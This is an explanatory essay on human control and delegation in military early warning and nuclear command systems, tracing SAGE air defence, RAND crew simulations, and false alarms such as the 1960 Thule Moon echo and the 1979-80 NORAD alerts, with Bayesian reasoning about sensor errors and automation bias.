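# Human control and delegation in AI-assisted early warning and command systems

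## What early warning and command systems do, and what delegation means

An early warning system detects an attack, or preparations for one, and reports it soon enough for somebody to act. Command and control covers the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. In practice armed forces build the two together. When the weapons are nuclear, specialists call the combination nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The primer *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that the American version has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

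Computers entered this work in the early 1950s, when the United States wanted to track Soviet bombers faster than people could plot them by hand. Their use later spread to missile warning satellites, ship defence and the Maven Smart System, the data-fusion and targeting software that Palantir built for the Pentagon, and continued into the Iran war of 2026. The promise has remained much the same, to detect attacks sooner and respond faster. With each new system, people also stopped making some judgement they used to make. We need to know how a warning travels and who can check it on the way to identify that judgement and whether anyone could take it back.

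### One report, from sensor to launch order

Suppose that Russia launches missiles at the United States. A sensor detects something, a processor turns the signal into an event, and data fusion combines that event with reports from other sensors. People then assess whether it is an attack, a leader decides what to do, a command centre sends an order, and crews carry it out. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives times in minutes for these steps. Its timetable includes two commands, NORAD and STRATCOM. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack, and STRATCOM, the US Strategic Command, is responsible for US nuclear forces.

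| Minutes after launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust plume |
| 4 | Warning crews must state no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and call advisers to a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
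| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20 to 27 | Crews authenticate the order and launch land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The early rows leave out much of the technical detail. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes some of it, using a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and that newer rules may have replaced. STRATCOM divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means distinguishing a launch from known satellites and from noise such as the aurora or solar glare. In discrimination, analysts and software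 use the launch point and heading to work out whether the missile threatens anyone the system protects. Notification means sending the result to command centres by computer link or voice. A ground station in Colorado merges the satellite data into event reports, which the warning centres receive over more than one communications path.

People make the assessment through a conference procedure. *Defensive Watch*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1985, described NORAD's director checking with the sensor sites while the Pentagon brought the command posts onto one call. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that advisers describe the attack and explain the options to the president, but only the president has the authority to order a launch. The order contains the launch time, the chosen option and the codes, and is about half the length of a tweet by Blair's count.

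Blair's timetable seems to conflict with dual phenomenology, a rule that most accounts of American warning stress. The rule requires two kinds of sensor, relying on different physical effects, to detect an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's sequence, however, the president is already hearing response options when the radars first pick up the missiles. Most likely, satellite data are enough to open the conference and radar data are needed to confirm the attack. The confirmation would then arrive while the president is deliberating, perhaps with only a few minutes left.

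Blair estimates that a president would have about seven minutes to deliberate, while an issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives at most twelve. A critique from the Carter administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), raised an objection that applies to both estimates. It accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but argued that policy should not require him to.

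An air raid usually leaves more time to respond. Blair estimates that American bombers based at home would need eight to twelve hours before they could attack Russia, and a defender who spots bombers far out also has hours. A raid from nearby leaves much less time. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates at a radar in Hawaii picked up a large formation 137 miles away. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts that one of them tested the equipment, found no fault and reported to headquarters, which replied that the planes were friendly B-17 bombers. At the speeds of the day, the attackers were still most of an hour from Pearl Harbor. The radar and telephone had worked, but headquarters misjudged the report and left most of the available time unused.

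Both of these cases concern tactical warning, which is warning that an attack has begun. Strategic warning is the judgement that somebody is preparing an attack, which analysts make from intelligence hours to months ahead. (Usage varies. Saltini and colleagues also apply "strategic warning" to satellites and radars, and Hayes complains that the STRATCOM instruction conflates the two ideas.) There is no launch to set a deadline, and the evidence usually has a possible innocent explanation, but good strategic warning gives more time for everything that follows. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) distinguished windows of minutes from windows of hours or days. They recommended better detection of an adversary's preparations, so that staff could develop options before any missile was launched. They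 also opposed giving up the ability to launch quickly, arguing that the threat of a quick launch helps deter an attack.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A commander can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to believe an alarm if they know how likely an attack was before the alarm, how often the sensor detects a real attack, and how often it raises an alarm when there is none.

P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

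Here P(alarm) counts every alarm, true or false. In the following example, whose figures are invented, the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in a million. A satellite system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 peaceful hours, or about once every fourteen months. Over ten billion hours there would be 10,000 attacks. The system would detect 9,900 of them and raise about a million false alarms. So the chance that an alarm signals an attack is 9,900 in 1,009,900, or about 1%. The chance is this low, even though the system detects 99% of attacks, because attacks are so rare.

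If the system also had a radar with the same two error rates, and the radar's errors were independent of the satellites' errors, the radar would repeat only about 100 of the million false satellite alarms. It would confirm 9,801 of the 9,900 attacks that the satellites detect. When both raised an alarm, the probability of an attack would therefore be about 99%.

That result depends heavily on the satellites and radar being independent. Suppose instead that half of the satellites' false alarms also appear on the radar, perhaps because both feed the same faulty computer. The two would then agree on about 500,000 false alarms and the same 9,801 real attacks. The second report would look exactly like corroboration, but it would raise the chance of an attack only from 1% to about 2%.

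Engineers can also reduce false alarms by raising the sensor's threshold, but it will then miss more attacks. If they made the satellites less sensitive, so that false alarms fell to 1 in a million hours and detection fell to 90%, a single alarm would mean an attack nearly half the time. But the satellites would miss 1,000 of the 10,000 attacks instead of 100. Requiring both sensors to agree also increases the number of missed attacks, but only to 199.

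STRATCOM's 2011 instruction says that crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". STRATCOM made this choice in opposite ways for two kinds of user. For attacks on North America, it asked for unambiguous warning. For commanders overseas, who face short-range missiles that arrive very quickly, it adopted "assured" warning, in which reports go out as fast as possible and everyone accepts more false ones. That seems reasonable when the response is to take shelter. But Hayes points out that the same satellites and much of the same ground equipment serve both purposes, so a fault in them can affect both kinds of warning.

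The least reliable number in the example is the starting probability of an attack, and the result is very sensitive to it. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory observe that judgements of how likely nuclear war is usually rest on intuition. If a crisis led a commander to put the chance of an attack in the next hour at 1 in 1,000, the same single satellite alarm would imply an attack with a probability of about 91%. Strategic warning therefore affects how commanders interpret tactical warning. A mistaken belief that the enemy is preparing to strike makes a false alarm far more convincing, even if the sensors work no differently.

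When software merges sources before a person sees them, the operator sees one merged track and cannot tell from it how often the sensors go wrong together. Whether the result was 2%, 99% or something in between depended on that rate. Dual phenomenology helps with part of the problem, since glare that confuses an infrared satellite should not affect a radar, but it gives no protection against an error in the computers that both reports pass through. The American system handles a simple version of the problem every day. It sends each event report over a fast path and also over a slower path built to survive an attack, and software then has to delete the second copy so that the centre does not process one event twice. Duplicate messages are easy to handle because the designers know that the copies exist. It is much harder to notice that two intelligence reports rest on the same intercepted call,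 or that two image classifiers were trained on the same mislabelled photographs.

Modern fusion software pools many more sources than this. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palantir product, based on the company's own account, that takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media posts. Such products are one kind of decision support system, software that sorts data, proposes options or ranks targets for a person who formally decides. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. They could be right, because a program with a sound estimate of shared errors would do the arithmetic above better than most people under stress. To do so, however, the program has to record where each report came from, and the display has to show that record for the person at the screen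 to check the result.

Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who led Project Maven, raises a related worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Errors could spread from one linked system to the next, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they were seeing, particularly if it was used in an intelligence system that nobody thinks of as nuclear. His argument is about how such systems connect, and he cites no recorded case.

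### Formal and practical delegation

Delegation means leaving a judgement to a machine. It can be formal, as when a regulation or an order authorises the system to classify a track, or to fire, without human approval. It can also be practical, as when a person keeps the authority to approve the system's outputs but approves them without being able to check them.

The usual terms for human control describe only the formal arrangement. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Governments have not settled even on these meanings, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States has promised a human "in the loop" for actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, while for other weapons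 it asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Su and colleagues call a lower bar.

Under the STRATCOM instruction, an operator who releases a theatre missile warning in peacetime must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one. Both procedures have a human in the loop, so that label does not distinguish between them. The second press guards against accidental release, but it gives the operator no new information about whether the missile is real.

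In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why practical delegation is so hard to avoid. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She concluded that this human monitor "has been given an impossible task." Designers install the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if they automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule the machine.

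As a solution, she suggested that the computer could make decisions by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. This is uncomfortable for an armed force because it sacrifices some of the speed the computer was bought to provide.

To refuse an output, then, a person needs time, independent evidence, competence and authority. Having three of them is not enough.

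The time available for a decision has to include time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A missile from Russia is in flight for about half an hour. Warning crews on shift presumably already have a feel for the situation, but a president whom aides have just woken does not.

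Independent evidence is evidence that did not pass through the system in question. A second screen fed by the same database does not count, for the reason the 2% case showed.

People need to be competent before a crisis begins, and Chambers and colleagues make preparing senior advisers one of their main recommendations. Even for competent people, checking a computer takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

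An operator's authority depends partly on written rules. According to a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, summarised by Su and colleagues, operators must be able to exercise judgement, limit or change the task, and interrupt the system or switch it off. Authority also depends on what happens to an operator who refuses and turns out to be wrong. In the theatre warning procedures that Hayes reproduces, an operator who fails to release a valid missile event has caused a "mission failure". If the operator releases a false one, the crew sends a cancellation message and corrects the report by voice. This may be the right balance for warnings that send soldiers to shelter, but operators under such rules are unlikely to hold back a doubtful report.

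When any of these conditions is weak, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence over other evidence, is more likely. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence ambiguous, and later experiments have tried to measure it in military settings. A machine's silence matters as much as its output. According to vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm stops working.

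### How dependence could form

A command depends on a system or data source when it can no longer do a task to the required standard or speed without it. Daily use does not prove dependence, because the command may have kept another way to do the task. There are four plausible routes from use to dependence, which are hypotheses to test against the history of these systems.

The simplest explanation for how dependence forms is that the command withdraws the old tools. Once a computer tracks the aircraft, the plotting boards and the people who staffed them cost money and appear to do nothing. If this is how dependence forms, the record should show commands giving up the older method before anyone had found out whether they could manage without it. The STRATCOM instruction is some evidence against this. It kept a fallback in which sensor sites would read out event data by voice, in fixed formats,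 if the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's bunker in Colorado, stopped working. How quickly crews could warn this way is not public.

Operators may also lose the skill to work unaided, even where the tools survive. Bainbridge held that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. She suspected that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators used to working with computer displays could struggle badly if they lost them in an emergency. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A review of case studies, *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology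 had become faster and more reliable. It drew on published or reported cases, so it could not establish how common the ironies are. Armed forces drill far more than chemical plants do, so the argument may apply to them only in part, and the best evidence would be how crews performed when a system failed.

Staff may build drills around a command's main system. Crews then practise a checklist or message format written for when that system is running, and later follow it under pressure. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when something unforeseen happens. If staff do build drills this way, the record should show that commands seldom rehearsed the loss of their main system and coped badly when they lost it. Drills can also come to resemble real events. In the voice reports that STRATCOM prescribed for theatre warning, a drill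 follows the same script as a real launch, except that the word "exercise" is spoken three times at the start. Blair writes that he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one, but he gives no date or document for it.

Secrecy could also keep outsiders from checking how well these systems work. The STRATCOM instruction lists ten measures of how well theatre warning performs, and the censor removed all ten from the released copy. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which covers the testing of nuclear weapons and their command links, reports that the public knows which tests take place but the quantitative results stay classified. Wood and colleagues admit that they had to rely on educated guesswork for the more secret military systems. A military has good reasons to hide a warning system's weak points from an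 enemy, but this means that the people who know the error rates are mostly those who built the system or work with it, and a legislature that asks whether the command could do without it has to take their word.

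## 1949 to 1963: air defence by computer, and crews trained on simulated attacks

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Until then, American planners could hope to wear an attacker down by destroying a few bombers in each raid. Once bombers carried atomic weapons, those that got through on the first night could do unacceptable damage. By the end of 1950 the United States had authorised a network of 75 radar stations, but some critics expected it to stop only 5 to 30% of an attacking force. These estimates disturbed the Secretary of the Air Force enough for him to commission new studies, according to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, an official history by the Air Defense Command (ADC), which guarded the continental United States. Those studies led to a computer network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE).

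Part of the problem was that information moved slowly after a radar had detected something. An operator watched for echoes on a round screen and read their positions out over a telephone. A plotter marked them on a board in grease pencil. A controller then worked out an interception course, often with a circular slide rule, and talked the fighter pilot towards the target. According to *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a history of these systems, experience had shown that the spoken reports caused the most errors and delays. Analysts at RAND, a research corporation that worked mainly for the Air Force, noticed a more worrying problem in the exercises. When the number of unknown aircraft rose beyond a certain point, a crew handled fewer aircraft than it had under a lighter load.

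When reports came in too fast, crews coped partly by passing on the ones that seemed to matter and dropping the rest. The Royal Air Force had made this a formal job, with officers who filtered radar reports before commanders saw them. Volmar argues that advocates of automated air defence underestimated how much this human filtering contributed.

### The automation debate, 1951 to 1953

The strongest supporters of a central computer were scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the civilian leaders of the Air Force. In 1951 an MIT study called Project Charles recommended high-speed digital computers for air defence, and MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory to develop the idea. In earlier tests, the laboratory's engineers had converted radar signals into digital form, sent them over a commercial telephone line and fed them into MIT's Whirlwind computer. Because of equipment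 faults and poor weather, however, the tests proved little more than that a computer could receive radar data.

ADC's commander, General Benjamin Chidlaw, preferred a less ambitious scheme from the University of Michigan, the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS). An operator would use a trackball or joystick to place a marker on each aircraft. Electronics would then follow the aircraft from one radar sweep to the next, unless it turned too sharply, and send its position to other centres. Experiments suggested that one operator could watch about ten aircraft. Chidlaw wanted ADIS ready for use against bombers by 1955 and proposed that MIT develop its system, which would be ready later, for defence against ballistic missiles.

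Both sides wanted to automate the spoken reports, but they disagreed, mainly about how much else to automate. With ADIS, a person would still choose which radar echoes to enter, so a crew under pressure could go on ignoring those it judged unimportant. Lincoln wanted one computer to take in the data from all the radars in a region and do most of the sorting. Lincoln estimated that each installation could follow 600 aircraft at once.

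The evidence about how many bombers such a system would stop was weak. In 1952 about thirty scientists, known as the Summer Study Group, concluded that existing and planned defences would destroy 20% of attackers at best. They thought a concentrated effort could raise this to 60 to 70%. But their plan also included a distant radar line across Canada, better fighters and new air-to-air missiles, and it relied on technical breakthroughs they expected but did not yet have. The estimate therefore could not show how much the computer would add.

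General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, doubted that any defence was worth so much money. He told Congress in March 1953 that destroying 25% of a raid would be a very good result, and that the Air Force's own bombers were better protection. As evidence, he cited a wartime colleague's view that steady losses of 4% per raid would have broken the morale of American bomber crews. That figure makes sense for a long campaign, because a crew with a 96% chance of surviving each mission has only about a 36% chance of surviving 25. It has little bearing on a single atomic raid, because 96% of the bombers would still get through.

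Each team also attacked the other's timetable. Michigan's engineers said that they could have ADIS working by 1955 and that MIT's computer would take until 1958 or 1960. Jay Forrester, who led MIT's computer work, said that ADIS could not be ready before 1958 and that Lincoln was on course for 1955. Volmar considers Forrester's criticism of ADIS reasonable engineering practice, but Forrester's own project took until June 1958, when the first SAGE sector became operational. Whether ADIS would have been ready sooner is unknown, because the Air Force withdrew its support in May 1953.

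In a letter telling Chidlaw about that decision, the general in charge of Air Force research said it was made "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". McMullen records that at the end of the year Lincoln was still preparing to test a model system with three radars and at most 64 aircraft tracks, so the Air Force had chosen the central computer before anyone had seen it handle even a small air battle. That October, after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon, the National Security Council approved a set of air defence improvements, including automated data handling, at an estimated cost of $20 billion over five years.

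### How SAGE divided the work

Lincoln's proposal of January 1953 presented the computer as an aid to crews who would keep their familiar duties. The work had five main steps.

| Step | What the machine did | What a person still decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Turned radar echoes into digital messages and sent them over telephone lines | Very little, since nobody had to read the echoes aloud |
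| Tracking | Matched new reports to known aircraft and updated their positions | Whether to start or correct a track that the computer had handled badly |
| Identification | Compared each track with flight plans and transponder replies | Whether the aircraft was friendly, hostile or unknown |
| Weapon assignment | Recommended a fighter, missile or gun | Whether to attack, and with which weapon |
| Guidance | Calculated a course and sent it to the pilot or autopilot | Whether to intervene |

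A typical search radar turned once every 15 seconds, and the computer had to finish processing one sweep's data before the next arrived. Lincoln's engineers planned for this to take just over ten seconds and reserved the remaining 4.7 seconds for future tasks.

Operators selected tracks with a light gun, a light detector shaped like a pistol. The computer drew the symbols on the screen one at a time. When an operator pointed the gun at a symbol and pulled the trigger, the gun detected the flash as the computer drew that symbol, and the computer identified the track from the timing. The operator could then use switches to ask for more information or give an instruction about that aircraft.

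A person was in the loop for weapon assignment and on the loop for guidance. Under the proposal, people would "monitor and approve any decisions made by the machine" that affected the safety of men and aircraft. But operators would see a picture the computer had already processed, whereas their predecessors had seen raw radar echoes. An operator approving a hostile label could question it, but would have less independent evidence about whether the track was real.

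The choice of weapon also affected how late a person could correct a mistake. A fighter pilot following SAGE's directions could still look at the target before firing. Bomarc, an unmanned long-range anti-aircraft missile, followed radio commands from the ground until its own radar picked up the target.

The operating plan of 1955 was more candid about the scale of the change than Lincoln's proposal had been. In its foreword, ADC's vice commander, General Frederic Smith, called SAGE a "complete departure" from many existing methods. Radar stations that had directed their own fighters would now mainly supply data to a distant computer. Nor did the machine save people. An internal RAND account from 1956, reprinted in SDC's *Some Documents of Historical Interest*, put the operating crew of one centre at more than a hundred officers and airmen. It expected SAGE to need more people than manual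 air defence, with greater individual skill. (SDC, the System Development Corporation, was the company that RAND later created for this work.)

In 1956 Lincoln reported that the SAGE computers then in production could not follow as many aircraft as planned, and the Air Force ordered a memory about eight times larger. By the end of that year Air Force staff expected a capacity of 100 tracks instead of the specified 400. General Earle Partridge, the commander of the joint air defence force, still wanted SAGE as soon as possible because he believed that even a degraded version would be far better than the manual system.

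### Casey, Cowboy, Cobra and Cogwheel

While MIT worked on replacing much of the manual system, a group at RAND was studying the people who ran it. In 1951 the psychologists John Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman and the mathematician Allen Newell began building a copy of the air defence direction centre near Tacoma, Washington. They wanted to see how a whole crew behaved as its workload rose.

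Their first experiment, Casey, ran from February to June 1952 with 28 male university students. The students worked 54 four-hour sessions using the Tacoma centre's procedures. The researchers watched from behind one-way glass and recorded their conversations. The simulated radars covered 100,000 square miles. Even with only 20 aircraft in the air on average, a session required at least 10,000 computed values. RAND's machines printed the radar pictures on long stacks of paper, and a motor moved the sheets past a lit screen twice a minute.

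The students did better than the military crew the researchers had observed in Tacoma. They also handled similar loads with less and less effort, largely because they learned to ignore irrelevant reports. The researchers suspected the students were trying harder because they were being watched, so they ended with two much harder seven-hour sessions. The students managed the first. In the last hours of the second, their rate of successful identifications and interceptions fell well below its earlier level, reproducing in a laboratory the breakdown that RAND's analysts had noticed in exercises.

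Cowboy followed in January and February 1953, with about 40 officers and airmen in place of students. The researchers added a neighbouring direction centre and a higher control centre, and made the problems harder as the crew improved over 22 eight-hour sessions. According to SDC, the crew learned to cope with problems it could not have handled without this training. That may be true, but no untrained crew faced the same problems for comparison, and security rules prevented publication of the performance figures.

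Cobra and Cogwheel, both in 1954, used much the same set-up for other purposes. Cobra, in February, mainly taught RAND's new staff how the work was done. Cogwheel, over two weeks in June, taught officers from a Californian air division how to run the training themselves. The researchers collected data from both, but these exercises should not count as further independent confirmations of Casey.

The team concluded from the four runs that crews should practise together as a unit, face gradually heavier loads, understand how their own jobs served the whole, and discuss their performance soon afterwards. Volmar points out that the experiments had no hypotheses or controls that could confirm these principles, and that most of the principles were already standard military doctrine. The researchers admitted in 1959 that they had collected far more data than they could analyse and had lost hundreds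 of "very pretty hypotheses" in it. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that researchers could use a simulation to keep a crew busy with realistic work and to overload it at will.

### The System Training Program

ADC was interested in Cowboy mainly because it offered realistic practice at low cost. RAND had estimated the marginal cost at about $500 a session, far less than flying real aircraft. Fourteen officers from ADC headquarters, including General Smith, came to watch parts of the run. A joint study group recommended a national programme in May 1953, and on 21 August RAND signed a contract for what became the System Training Program.

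The programme moved the simulation from the laboratory to working equipment. RAND used computers to calculate a raid and record its radar echoes on film. A machine at the radar station then converted the film into signals and fed them to the real radar screens, while staff followed scripts to imitate telephone calls from outside. The designers wanted stations that could switch quickly between simulated and real data. By 1956 each air division in the programme was receiving two new training problems a month.

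This was convenient, but it put a practice attack on the same screens that would show a real one. Even improvised simulations had confused people outside the room. Volmar quotes an Air Force officer's recollection that radar crews in northern Japan in the early 1950s ran imaginary flights towards Soviet territory. Real Soviet fighters soon appeared on the radar, apparently because someone had been listening to the crews' radio reports. In November 1979 a "war game" tape did produce a false attack warning at NORAD, as Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* recounts.

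The simulated raids differed from real ones in ways that could have taught crews the wrong lessons. RAND had fixed the bombers' routes on film in advance, so the bombers could not react to the fighters sent against them. A crew could become very good at intercepting them without learning to deal with evasion. The bombers also stayed on the screen after the crew had declared them shot down. For Casey, the researchers had also discarded tracks that behaved too confusingly, such as aircraft that reached unbelievable speeds or flew through mountains. This made the exercise more believable, but a crew might see such tracks if an enemy was jamming the radar or the equipment had failed.

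The students' most useful habit, ignoring reports that seemed irrelevant, probably helps on most days, when nearly all traffic is harmless. But it could also help an attacker who managed to look like ordinary traffic, and a crew that practised mainly on recognisable raids would have little chance to find this out. Unlike in a real attack, crews also knew when an exercise was about to start and learned afterwards what the right answers had been.

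The training may still have been useful, but the Air Force expanded it before finding out how well it worked. In October 1954 it approved plans for 152 sites, although a first field test had just shown that the equipment was unsuitable without changes. The first controlled comparisons, made at three locations between 1956 and 1958, were between crews that took part in the simulations and crews that did not. Two of the three studies reported statistically significant improvements on some measures, but equipment faults, cancelled sessions and changes in the crews weakened even those results.

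The programme also led to an unplanned role for RAND in programming SAGE. SAGE needed enormous computer programs, which had to fit each centre's local geography and change whenever the weapons or radars changed. RAND had become one of the few organisations with experience of programming on this scale, and in 1955 it agreed to take on most of the work. Its managers felt that the job conflicted with RAND's main purpose but, according to SDC, accepted because no other contractor was available. Before any SAGE sector was in service, ADC had come to depend on an outside company for the programs that would run its main system.

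### Jamming, missiles and the return of manual control

A jammer transmits noise on the radar's frequency. An experienced operator watching an unprocessed radar display may recognise the interference and work around it, but equipment that converts echoes into reports automatically may lose the aircraft or send many false reports. SAGE's data links ran at 1,300 bits per second. If each report took 82 bits, as in Michigan's rival design, a link could carry only about 240 reports during a 15-second sweep, so false reports could crowd out those of real aircraft.

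In December 1955 General Stanley Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft units, warned that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to jammed radars and broken communications. He had a stake in the argument, because he wanted his batteries to choose their own targets and was defending the Army's own control system, Missile Master. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense gave SAGE overall control but routed its commands to the batteries through Missile Master. The decision left open whether Mickelsen was right about jamming.

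The historian Paul Edwards later wrote that SAGE was easily jammed and that testers had fudged trials to hide its flaws. Volmar thinks Edwards got some facts wrong but accepts his general criticism. The claim that SAGE was easily jammed is therefore plausible, but it relies more on critics' judgement than on published measurements, and no Soviet raid ever tested it.

Ballistic missiles were a more fundamental problem. The Soviet Union put its money into missiles instead of the large bomber fleet that SAGE was built to fight. SAGE could not intercept missiles, and its computers sat in surface buildings that missiles could destroy before any bombers arrived. In November 1958, less than five months after the first sector opened, ADC proposed moving newer computers into hardened underground centres. The Air Force suspended that plan late in 1959.

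The Air Force completed 22 of the 46 direction centres once planned. By 1963 it had closed five of them, none of which had operated for more than four years. The last six ran until 1983. The total cost in the original plan was about $1 billion, but by 1962 the programme cost $2 billion a year.

In 1962 planners also began to bring back manual control. They chose some radar sites for hand-operated command posts, which would take over if missiles destroyed the local SAGE centre. This is fairly good evidence that the Air Force had come to depend on SAGE, because it now had to pay to restore part of the radar stations' earlier ability to direct the air battle. Later in the decade it fitted the backup posts with computers of their own.

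### The Moon over Greenland, October 1960

As missiles replaced bombers as the main threat, the United States built long-range radars to detect them. On 5 October 1960 the radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up the Moon and reported to NORAD that a massive Soviet missile attack was under way. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the reported certainty as 99.9%.

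The error most likely arose because the radar matched the Moon's echoes to the wrong pulses. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while one from a missile 4,500 kilometres away takes about 0.03 seconds. A radar that sends pulses a fraction of a second apart will have sent many more by the time the Moon's echo arrives. If its equipment matches that echo to a recent pulse, it will calculate a distance of only a few thousand kilometres. The 99.9% figure presumably measured how closely the signals matched the designers' idea of an attack, so it could not have accounted for the possibility that they had overlooked the Moon.

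Two press accounts of how seriously NORAD took the report rely on the same source, the Union of Concerned Scientists. Gulf News writes that the radar reported dozens of missiles and that NORAD went to its maximum alert level, citing the organisation for the alert level. The other account is a press report held by the National Security Archive. The Archive's own history of missile warning confirms the basic event and attributes the false report to "echoes from the moon".

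The best reason to doubt the warning was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day visiting the United Nations, which made a surprise attack on the United States very unlikely. It is less clear how much weight the officers on duty gave to this. They could not check the radar's report against a second kind of sensor, because infrared satellites did not enter regular service until the 1970s.

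## 1964 to 1980: linked missile warning and the false alerts at NORAD

In the two decades after the false alarm at Thule, the United States added infrared satellites and more radars, and NORAD linked them through central computers. The satellites made it much easier to recognize a false alarm, but the computers could also produce one themselves. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers' screens showed mass Soviet attacks that no satellite or radar had detected.

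### Sensors, computers and command posts

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a commentary on declassified documents, gives the warning time that each sensor provided.

| Sensor | In use by | What it detected | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars | Early 1960s | Missiles in flight from the Soviet Union | About 15 minutes' warning |
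| Over-the-horizon radars | Mid to late 1960s | Missile launches | Detection 5 to 7 minutes after launch |
| 474N radars | Mid to late 1960s | Missiles from submarines near the coast | 3 to 7 minutes' warning |
| Defense Support Program satellites | Early 1970s | The hot exhaust of a rising missile | 25 to 30 minutes' warning |

The satellites added at least ten minutes to the warning BMEWS could give of a land-based missile, which had a flight time of about half an hour. They could add much less for a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast, because its whole flight was short.

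*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee by two of its members, describes four command posts that watched for an attack: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the new Pave Paws coastal radars sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three. For a submarine attack, SAC could therefore compare the display fed by the sensors with the one fed by NORAD. It could not check BMEWS data this way because BMEWS reported only to NORAD, although the satellites should have detected the same missiles.

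NORAD's computer system, called 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived. Making them do so took nearly a quarter of NORAD's software budget, and NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements. The system was due to reach "initial operational capability", its first approved working standard, in 1976, but the date slipped to November 1981. Meanwhile, NORAD relied on 427M for warning while still testing it.

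### Three levels of conference

When a sensor detected something unusual, duty officers at the command posts joined a missile display conference. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and forces took their first steps to survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

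Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. These concerned harmless physical events that the sensors had picked up, or changes to the sensors themselves. Another 147 conferences, about two a week, evaluated detections that might threaten North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none to a missile attack conference. (GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that same day, put the response below that level.)

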